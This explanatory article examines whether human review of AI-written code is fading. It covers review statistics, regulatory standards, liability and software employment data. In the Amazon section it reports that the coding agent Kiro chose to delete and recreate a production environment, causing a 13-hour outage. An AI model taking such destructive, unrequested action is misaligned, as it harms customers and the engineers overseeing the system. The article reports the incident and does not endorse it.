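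These teams chose to describe what they do. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, a May 2026 paper from Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń, gives a broader view. It examined AI-written pull requests in public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) and reports that 84% had either no recorded review or reviews by AI agents only.

That sounds like the end of human review, but the researchers also looked at projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests in their sample:

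| | AI-written, all projects | AI-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Some human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared projects, people were about as likely to take part whether an AI or a person had written the code. The 84% therefore largely reflects which projects the AI-written changes came from, and is only weak evidence that people neglect AI-written code in particular.

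A missing comment also doesn't prove that nobody read the code. A maintainer can read a two-line fix, find nothing wrong and merge it without writing anything. The developer who used the agent may have read the code before opening the pull request. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether someone had read the code without commenting or nobody had read it. They also didn't separate merged changes from rejected ones, so some of the unreviewed pull requests may never have been merged.

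The count can also overstate human review. It included people who wrote only "thanks" or "LGTM" ("looks good to me") and people who told an agent to fix a failed test. Such instructions to agents made up about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes in the shared projects, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Some of the 30% who took part were managing an agent and may not have read its code. The study is better evidence of how people's role in review is changing than of how much code goes unread.

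### Amazon adds reviews

In March 2026 Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours. The company blamed a faulty software release, according to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's shops, called engineers to a meeting about this outage and other recent failures.

His briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors, as quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Fortune (2026) relayed the newspaper's finding that, before the meeting, someone had deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from a document prepared for it.

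Amazon disputed much of this. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon argued that the real cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let one team's error spread too widely. That explains why the failure was so large, but the AI's advice still contributed to it. A reviewer who knew the wiki was out of date might have prevented the failure.

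The two sides also disagree about the new rules. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg reported that Amazon told Fortune they don't need this sign-off. In its own statement, Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false.

But Amazon does appear to have tightened review for everyone working on its most important systems. NDTV, citing internal documents seen by Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two reviews and document a change before releasing it. This is compatible with Amazon's denial, because the rule applied to all changes and wasn't specific to AI.

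An earlier failure at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, was more closely connected with AI agents. In mid-December 2025 one of its systems was interrupted for 13 hours. GeekWire reported that four people had told the Financial Times that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed the engineer's overly broad access rights and said the failure affected only a tool that customers use to track their costs. According to The Stack, Amazon nonetheless introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to systems in use by customers, without saying who counts as a peer.

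Amazon added a second review to a limited set of critical systems for three months, but none of these reports says that its retail engineers had stopped reviewing one another's code before March. The reports therefore don't show that Amazon dropped human review, suffered for it and brought it back, which would make Musk's forecast look considerably weaker. Both Monperrus and Yang and colleagues could accept the added review as a reasonable use of people's time.

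## Which rules require a human reviewer?

Monperrus would have people continue to review regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. But several of the best-known rules on software make someone accountable for a change without requiring anyone to read it.

Rules on code review can make four demands that are easy to confuse: that code be reviewed, that someone other than the author review it, that the reviewer be a person, and that a named person answer for the change. Suppose a coding agent changes a web shop's checkout code, a second agent reviews the change, and the shop's manager approves it on his phone without opening the diff. An agent other than the author has reviewed the change and the manager is answerable for it, but no person has read the code.

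### Card payments

PCI DSS, a security standard for businesses that handle card data, is the rule that matters most to the web shop. Card companies enforce it mainly through contracts. The current version, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), requires a business to review its custom software for security weaknesses before release. The review can be manual, automated or both.

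Manual review carries two extra conditions. The reviewer must know secure coding and must not have written the code, and management must approve the change. "Management" can be anyone formally accountable for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code. Neither condition applies to a purely automated review. The Council wanted to stop people bypassing manual review, but as a result a business has less to do if it fully automates the review.

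Some businesses set themselves stricter rules. Stanford University IT's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews policy* requires people other than the author to review every code change to its payment software. *Code Reviews*, a guide that the security company SecurityMetrics updated in November 2026, applies the ban on authors reviewing their own code to automated review too. The guide seems to rely on an older version of the standard, because the requirement number it cites now covers keeping an inventory of software.

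### One change, two agents

Suppose the web shop's checkout sometimes times out while sending a card payment. A coding agent adds code to retry the payment, and a second agent reviews the change.

The second agent's review can probably meet the requirement, because the wording doesn't limit "automated processes" to older tools such as static analysers. The agent has to check the change against secure coding guidelines and look for existing and emerging vulnerabilities. The shop has to make any corrections before release and keep evidence for its assessor, who checks that real changes went through this process.

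The shop also needs documented approval from "authorized parties", a description of the change and its security impact, tests, and a plan for undoing the change. The requirement doesn't specify that the approver must be human, though the guidance beside it refers to "individuals with the appropriate authority and knowledge".

The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* is more direct. It says that AI shouldn't give management-level approvals because it can't accept responsibility, that a business shouldn't fully automate the path from writing software to deploying it, and that one person should be responsible for what an AI system does. These principles are only guidance, but an assessor would probably take them seriously.

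The person may not have to approve each change. In the Council's example, AI installs security patches on networked systems, and approval can range from a blanket decision to one for each system, depending on the risk. If an assessor accepted the same approach for code, the manager could approve in advance every checkout change that passes the second agent's review. The shop would still need paperwork for each change, because assessors pick recent changes and trace them to their records.

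Finally, the shop must separate roles so that only reviewed and approved changes reach customers. The Council explains that two people would then have to collude to hide something. Two agents running on the same model give weaker protection, because both can miss the same problem without colluding.

If the shop does all this, the retry code can go live without anyone having read it. A person will still assess the shop's compliance, because the PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) rules out AI in that role. But the assessor checks whether the shop followed its process and doesn't have to review the retry code.

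### Company accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the United States to personally certify its financial reports. The company must also maintain controls that keep the figures reliable. Auditors therefore care about software changes that could put wrong numbers in the accounts. If the web shop were listed, auditors would probably look at changes to the checkout but not to the help page.

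Auditors don't expect someone to have read every line of code. The accounting firm KPMG told clients in *From Theory to Practice* (2026) that these audits involve no blanket requirement to "document and explain all code". Auditors need evidence that the controls work. They may inspect the code if an important control depends on custom logic, but they can also rerun that logic on independent data.

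Approval and independence get more attention. KPMG describes an audit of a manufacturer in which the auditors hadn't checked whether the business approved changes before they went live or whether developers were testing their own work. They had also accepted a manager's account of the review process without inspecting the evidence. At an insurer, auditors tested a manual procedure for separating duties, although the control that mattered was an automated workflow in the company's development software. KPMG advises testing how the workflow is configured, including who can approve what. Software can therefore enforce the rule that developers don't approve their own changes.

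Newer guidance on AI is similarly flexible. COSO, a private body whose framework many companies use to design these controls, commissioned Emett, Eulerich and colleagues (2026) to adapt the framework to generative AI. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* recommends independent checks, "human or automated", for changes to AI systems, and human involvement in proportion to the risk. It leaves changes to ordinary software to existing guidance. In a commentary on the paper, UWCISA (2026), a University of Waterloo centre for information systems assurance, was stricter and called the human reviewer the control itself.

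### Aircraft, medical devices and security

DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, comes closest to requiring a human reviewer. It sorts software into five levels according to how much harm a failure could do. At the top three levels, the developer must show through reviews or analyses that the code meets its detailed requirements, and at the top two this check must be independent. The standard defines independence as having a person other than the developer do the checking, but it also allows a tool to do equivalent work.

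A company that wants to rely on such a tool without checking its output has to qualify it, which means proving that it does its job reliably. LDRA, which sells verification tools for aviation, says qualified tools can automate some of the required checks. An AI reviewer would be much harder to qualify than a conventional analyser, because its findings vary from run to run. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, tells new applicants to use DO-178C but may accept other ways of showing that software is safe.

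IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, doesn't require a person to read code changes, though a manufacturer's own procedures may. For software whose failure could injure someone, manufacturers must verify each unit of code against set criteria, but can choose the method, such as testing. They may change the software only in response to an approved change request.

In the United States, NIST's *SSDF Version 1.1* recommends practices for secure software and lets an organisation choose code review, code analysis or both. It defines code review as a person looking directly at the code, and code analysis as using tools to find problems. P-SSCRM, a voluntary framework for protecting software supply chains, is stricter. Its *P.4.1 Security code review* calls for peer review of AI-generated code and describes manual review by another programmer as essential for finding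 deliberately planted weaknesses. Human reviewers can still miss these, as they did with the back door in XZ Utils.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software, and most of its duties start in December 2027. Manufacturers will have to test and review the security of their products regularly, but the Act has no rule on who or what reads the code. Someone must sign a declaration, with their name and position, that the whole product complies, including what may be millions of lines of code.

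| Rule | Must code be reviewed? | By someone other than the author? | By a person? | Who is answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Yes | If the review is manual | No | Whoever approves the change |
| US financial controls | Relevant changes need testing and approval | Yes | Not necessarily | Chief executive and finance chief |
| DO-178C | At the top three levels | At the top two levels | Yes, or an equivalent tool | Company seeking certification |
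| IEC 62304 | Verified, by review or other means | Not specified | Not specified | Manufacturer |
| NIST framework | Reviewed or analysed | Not specified | Optional | Not specified |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Product needs security tests and reviews | Not specified | Not specified | Manufacturer, with a named signatory |

### Who signs for a change to Linux?

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone, has a much clearer rule. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the person who submits a change to review all the AI-generated code in it and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant may find a bug, write and test a fix, and work out which maintainers should get it, but it must never send anything itself.

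AI agents also may not add a "Signed-off-by" line, which every kernel change needs. The line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. It doesn't by itself mean that the signer found the code correct. Maintainers who pass the change along add their own "Signed-off-by" lines, and people who have examined it can add "Reviewed-by". According to a change log in the Linux kernel documentation (2026), a seven-line addition to the project's guidelines in July 2026 carried the names of at least six people, three of them as reviewers.

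Human submitters also have to understand their changes. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tells them not to submit anything they can't defend, and lets maintainers reject changes that break this rule without a detailed review. A maintainer can ask the submitter to explain how the code works, which is a good way to check whether they have read it.

Otherwise the rule depends on trust. The AI policy, which shipped with Linux 7.0, grew out of a meeting of maintainers in late 2025. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that at the meeting the developer Sasha Levin promised to write down what they had agreed but not to enforce it. A submitter who signs without reading the code breaks the policy, but the signature doesn't show whether he read it.

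Linux also allows the person who asked for the AI's code to do the required review, and he may be too attached to his idea to notice what is wrong with it. Under PCI DSS, the developer who prompted the agent could likewise claim to be an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author. The Council's view that AI can't take responsibility suggests that the developer should count as the author, but the standard predates this problem and doesn't settle it.

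Other open-source projects differ on how much AI they allow. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and QEMU, which simulates computers in software, did the same in 2025. PyTorch now lets an AI reviewer approve some of its maintainers' changes.

### Liability for unread code

Skipping human review can be legally risky even where no rule requires a review. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, and skipping a customary check can count against the company.

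Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over its faulty 2024 update, alleging that the company would have found the error if it had tried the update on one computer before releasing it. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, without deciding whether CrowdStrike was at fault. CrowdStrike's automatic check of the update wasn't enough to get the claim dismissed. The case isn't about AI-written code, but a company that merged unread code after a faulty AI review could face a similar argument.

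A company that replaced human reviewers with AI would have a better defence if it could show that the AI caught more serious bugs than its staff did, and that it also tested the code and released it gradually. The standard of reasonable care may also change. If AI reviewers become much better than people at finding security holes, a company that relied only on human reviewers might look careless.

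In the European Union, new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Even a careful manufacturer can be liable for a defect that injures someone, damages their property or destroys their personal data. Human review is valuable under these rules only if it prevents defects, because showing that someone read the code is no defence. The rules don't cover purely financial losses, so a customer whom the web shop overcharged would have to rely on other laws.

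Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that uses a broad exclusion could refuse to pay for damage from AI-written code even if a person had reviewed the code.

### When approval becomes a formality

Most of these rules are better at ensuring that a person approves the code than that a person reviews it. Suppose one manager has to approve all 160 pull requests that the team of eight now produces each week. This takes more than 13 hours at five minutes each, or 80 minutes at 30 seconds each. The manager has a strong incentive to spend only 30 seconds on each, and the approvals look the same in the records unless someone compares the timestamps.

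KPMG suggests that formal sign-offs discourage rubber-stamping because they make people accountable. It was writing about access reviews, which check who can use a company's systems and typically happen periodically. A manager who has to sign off on dozens of code changes a day may skim them anyway, and then take the blame for mistakes he had no real chance of catching.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing financial controls, a control is deficient if the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do so effectively. This gives auditors grounds to object if a manager's approval is supposed to catch coding errors but he can't understand the code. In its advice on PCI DSS, the PCI Security Standards Council warns that code review is tiring and works best on small amounts of code. It recommends, but doesn't require, that businesses monitor reviewers' workload.

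Emett and colleagues offer a more practical test, based on what the person's approval depends on. In their accounting example, AI matches entries to supporting documents. If a manager approves the result using only the AI's output, the company is relying on the AI and needs the same standard of evidence as for any other financial control, including a record of the prompt, settings and model version. If an employee redoes all or a sample of the matching, the company isn't relying on the AI in this sense and may need less evidence.

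The same test would work for code review. If a manager approves the retry code because the second agent found no problems, the record has another name on it, but the shop is still relying on the agent and should have to show that the agent's reviews are reliable. If a colleague reads the code himself, the shop has a second source of evidence. Either would satisfy a rule that only requires an approval, and the manager's approval takes much less work.

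## What has happened to the jobs?

US employment of software developers rose by 1.4% in 2025, while employment of software testers fell by 7%. Newer data show workers in their early twenties having a much harder time than older ones. Code review can't explain much of this, because it takes only about three hours of a typical developer's week.

### Why automating a task need not remove a job

The time people spend on review is the product of three numbers:

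hours of human review = number of changes × share that people review × hours per review

The team of eight at first submitted 40 pull requests a week and spent half an hour reviewing each. The table shows how its reviewing hours change with these numbers.

| Pull requests a week | Share that people review | Time per review | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 30 minutes | 20 |
| 160 | 100% | 30 minutes | 80 |
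| 160 | 25% | 30 minutes | 20 |
| 160 | 25% | 60 minutes | 40 |
| 160 | 10% | 30 minutes | 8 |
| 640 | 10% | 30 minutes | 32 |

If output quadruples and each review takes the same time as before, review hours stay the same when people review a quarter of the changes and fall when they review less. But each review would probably take longer, because a team would normally hand the easy changes to AI and keep the hard ones. If reviews used to average half an hour and each hard change takes an hour, a team that reviews a quarter of its changes spends twice as long on review as it did before it had coding agents.

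If people review just 10% of the 160 pull requests, the team saves only 12 hours a week, or 90 minutes for each of its eight developers. The total is less than a third of one full-time job, and the developers all have plenty of other work.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics makes a similar point about work in general in *Employment Projections* (2026). Occupations combine many tasks, and a new technology can change how long each task takes without changing how many workers employers want. Cash machines, for example, took over much of a bank teller's work, but US banks went on adding tellers for decades, partly because branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Cheaper software could likewise lead companies to order more of it. However, the number of tellers did eventually fall.

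### Developers, testers and security analysts

The latest official figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, are for 2025. They cover *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* and *Information Security Analysts*, which includes many people who check code for weaknesses. The 2024 figures come from the Bureau's previous edition and, for security analysts, from O*NET OnLine's *New York Employment Trends*.

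| | Jobs, 2024 | Jobs, 2025 | Change | Median pay, May 2025 | Pay rise over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,693,800 | 1,717,800 | +1.4% | $135,980 | 2.2% |
| Software testers | 201,700 | 187,600 | −7.0% | $104,300 | 1.6% |
| Information security analysts | 182,800 | 192,900 | +5.5% | $129,180 | 3.4% |

Prices rose by about 2.4% over the same year, so only the security analysts got a real pay rise. Median pay can also rise because employers hire fewer beginners, even if nobody already in a job earns more.

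These figures are too old to test Musk's forecast. He made it in March 2026, and agents' share of pull requests on GitHub more than doubled over the next six months.

The Bureau expects all three occupations to be larger in 2035 than in 2025, but it projects less growth than it did a year ago. Its ten-year growth projection has fallen from 16% to 10% for developers, from 10% to 6% for testers, and from 29% to 21% for security analysts. Even the lower projections are poor evidence against Musk, because the Bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster.

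Job vacancy figures are more up to date, but they are mixed. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (October 2026) reported that US listings for software development had risen by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles. A month later, Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026) reported that demand for engineers had stalled, drawing partly on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies. Both can be right if much of the new demand comes from companies outside the technology industry.

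Some evidence supports that explanation. Colleges told the Associated Press that new computing graduates were increasingly finding work at smaller businesses that want help with AI (Hollingsworth and Forster 2026, *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*). One graduate sent out hundreds of applications before a civil engineering firm hired him as what its employee called an AI "evangelist".

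Security vacancies look much worse than security employment. Postings fell by 26.4% through September 2026 (Curry, 2026, *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26.4% as AI Roles Grow*). Jobs may not have fallen as much, since employers also advertise less when fewer people quit. But the drop in postings casts doubt on the Bureau's projection of 21% growth.

### Young workers

The best evidence on young workers comes from a Stanford team that uses payroll records from ADP, a company that handles pay for millions of US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026, updated in August) found no widespread job losses across the economy up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

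The 19% is a gap relative to less exposed jobs, not a fall in employment. If the number of young workers in less exposed jobs, such as health aides, grew from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would mean that the number in exposed jobs fell 11%, from 100 to about 89.

Software development is one of the most exposed occupations, and young developers seem to have done worse than that example. Tech Times UK put the fall in their employment at 20%. The Associated Press calculated that unemployment among recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering is about 7.1%, and they are less likely to have jobs than graduates in philosophy and art history. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) described a report that compared their prospects to graduating into a major recession. *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that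 entry-level postings for computer science graduates in New York City have also dropped sharply.

The Stanford researchers, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), suggest that AI replaces "codified knowledge", the kind people learn from books. New graduates have little else to offer an employer. The colleague at the web shop, by contrast, knew that the cart page had its own copy of the shipping rule because he had worked there for a while. Wladawsky-Berger also reports the finding that entry-level employment fell where AI mostly automates the work, but not where it mostly helps people do it.

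### Hiring that didn't happen

Weak hiring extends well beyond software. About 31.9 million people in the United States have white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the country's growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. These figures come from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises the report's findings.

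That shortfall depends on assuming the old trend would have continued, but the number of white-collar jobs has also fallen in absolute terms. It is about 700,000, or roughly 2%, below its level in April 2023, while employment in all other kinds of work has grown by 4.4 million.

The researchers say most of the missing workers were never hired. If ten of a company's 100 developers leave in a year and it replaces only five, it ends the year with 95 without dismissing anyone. The remaining staff may barely notice, but half of the people the company would normally have hired have to look elsewhere. Entry-level jobs are therefore a better place to look for AI's effects than layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

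Official data show a smaller effect. Employment in 18 occupations that the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI fell 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). Customer service representatives and some kinds of secretaries and salespeople had the heaviest losses.

### Is AI to blame?

AI didn't start the slump in software hiring. As the developer Pallas (2026) points out in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, developer postings on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November. ADP Research found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. In early 2024, AI agents could fix only a tiny share of the problems in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark.

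Two other causes fit the timing better. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, when much of life moved online, and later found they had more developers than they needed. The Federal Reserve also raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to over 5% in 2023. Higher rates particularly hurt companies that pay developers now to build products that may earn money years later. The Burning Glass researchers accept that both may account for part of the white-collar gap.

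Neither cause explains very well why the job market kept getting worse for young workers. The Federal Reserve began lowering rates in September 2024, and the pandemic hiring was several years ago. Yet the Stanford gap has widened steadily since the team first reported it in August 2025, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress in their summary of the update.

Fortune reported that critics objected to the original finding immediately. One possible objection is that any hiring slowdown hits beginners first, whatever its cause. That would explain why young workers do worse than older ones, but the Stanford team also compares young workers in more exposed jobs with those in less exposed jobs, who face the same economy. A harder objection is that software companies are both unusually exposed to AI and unusually sensitive to interest rates. The researchers addressed this in the 2025 version of their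 paper, finding that computing occupations alone didn't account for the pattern.

Another possibility is that companies used to remote work have offshored jobs to countries such as Poland or India, where a developer costs less than in Texas. The 2025 paper found that jobs suited to remote work and outsourcing didn't account for the whole pattern either. Rachitsky's data also show that openings for engineers stalled worldwide, which shouldn't have happened if companies were only moving jobs abroad. But a company can offshore its junior jobs while AI reduces demand for other roles, and US payroll data can't easily separate the two effects.

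The most likely explanation is that interest rates and earlier over-hiring caused most of the initial slump, and that AI is responsible for a growing part of what has happened to young workers since. AI could be having this effect even if it isn't doing their work. A manager who expects AI to write and review all code within two years has a reason not to hire a graduate today, even if they turn out to be wrong. Confident forecasts like Musk's could therefore leave some people without jobs before AI can replace them.

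### What has happened to review work?

None of these figures measures review separately, but data from the company that He and colleagues studied allow a rough estimate. Its pull requests tripled, while the share that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. For every 100 pull requests it once had, it now has 300, and people review 204 of them instead of 89, about 2.3 times as many. The number of reviewers grew by half, so each one reviews roughly 50% more pull requests than before. Unless the average review now takes about a third less time, a reviewer there spends more time on review than before AI began writing most of the code.

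This is one mid-sized company, but it shows that the share of code people review can fall a lot while they do more reviewing. It also fits the survey by Rahman and colleagues, in which more than three-quarters of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

The teams that gave up mandatory human review haven't reported job losses from it either. The OpenAI team whose agents do almost all of the reviewing grew from three engineers to seven. That team was building a new product and would probably have grown anyway, so this is weak evidence that the jobs are safe.

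The loss of about 14,100 software tester jobs in a year is the closest thing to evidence for Musk's forecast in the official statistics. Testers check software for a living, and AI can now write and run many of the tests they used to. But companies were moving testing to developers long before coding agents existed, and testers mostly run programs rather than read code changes. Their job losses may be better evidence about automated testing than about code review.

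Job advertisements could show whether employers want more people to check AI's work. Rachitsky and Tech Times UK both found that employers increasingly ask for AI skills, but "AI skills" can mean instructing an agent, building AI products or reviewing what an agent wrote.

### Who will learn to review?

Developers learn to judge code partly by criticising other people's and partly by having their own criticised. A new employee at the web shop who reviews the free-shipping fix has to work out where else the rule might appear. If an AI reviewer finds the cart page, she learns about that page but gets no practice in looking for such problems. If one agent also writes the fix and another approves it, she may never learn that the page exists.

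Weak hiring makes this worse, and the damage takes years to appear. Suppose developers need seven years to become good enough to review payment code, and half of them leave the profession before then. An industry that needs 10,000 new experts in 2033 has to hire 20,000 beginners in 2026. If it hires 12,000, it will have 6,000 new experts in 2033 and no quick way to get the other 4,000. Each company also has a reason to leave training to others, because a developer it has trained can leave for a competitor.

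AI can get in the way of learning, according to an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin that Anthropic published in January 2026. They had 52 mostly junior engineers complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster either. The experiment covered a single short session, so it can't show what happens over years of work.

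But the same experiment offers some evidence that AI can teach. Participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts, or who questioned it about the code it had written, did much better on the quiz than those who let it do the work. An AI tutor can also answer basic questions at any hour, as often as a beginner asks them. At Beko, the appliance maker, the AI reviewer wrote about 12 times as many comments per pull request as people did. Even if many were trivial, a beginner there got far more feedback than her colleagues would have given her.

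The World Economic Forum (2026) goes further and suggests jobs in which newcomers use AI to test ideas and help keep its output up to standard. It recommends introducing them gradually and in a structured way. This could work for the shop's help page, where a beginner can see whether the text is right. It is harder for the checkout code, because a beginner who doesn't yet know what can go wrong with a payment can't tell whether the AI has missed a problem. An experienced colleague would still need to check her judgement, which takes up some of the time AI was supposed to save.

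If AI becomes better than any person at reviewing code, companies won't need those 10,000 experts. But even Monperrus, who wants to end most human review, leaves high-risk changes and new architecture to people. His plan depends on a steady supply of developers who can judge such changes, but it removes much of the routine reviewing they would have practised on.

A team could deliberately keep some of that practice. Tufano and colleagues suggested that reviewers submit their own review before seeing the AI's, which would especially suit beginners. The new employee would read the shipping fix, write down what worried her, and then compare her notes with the AI reviewer's report to see what she had missed. She might sometimes catch something the AI hadn't.
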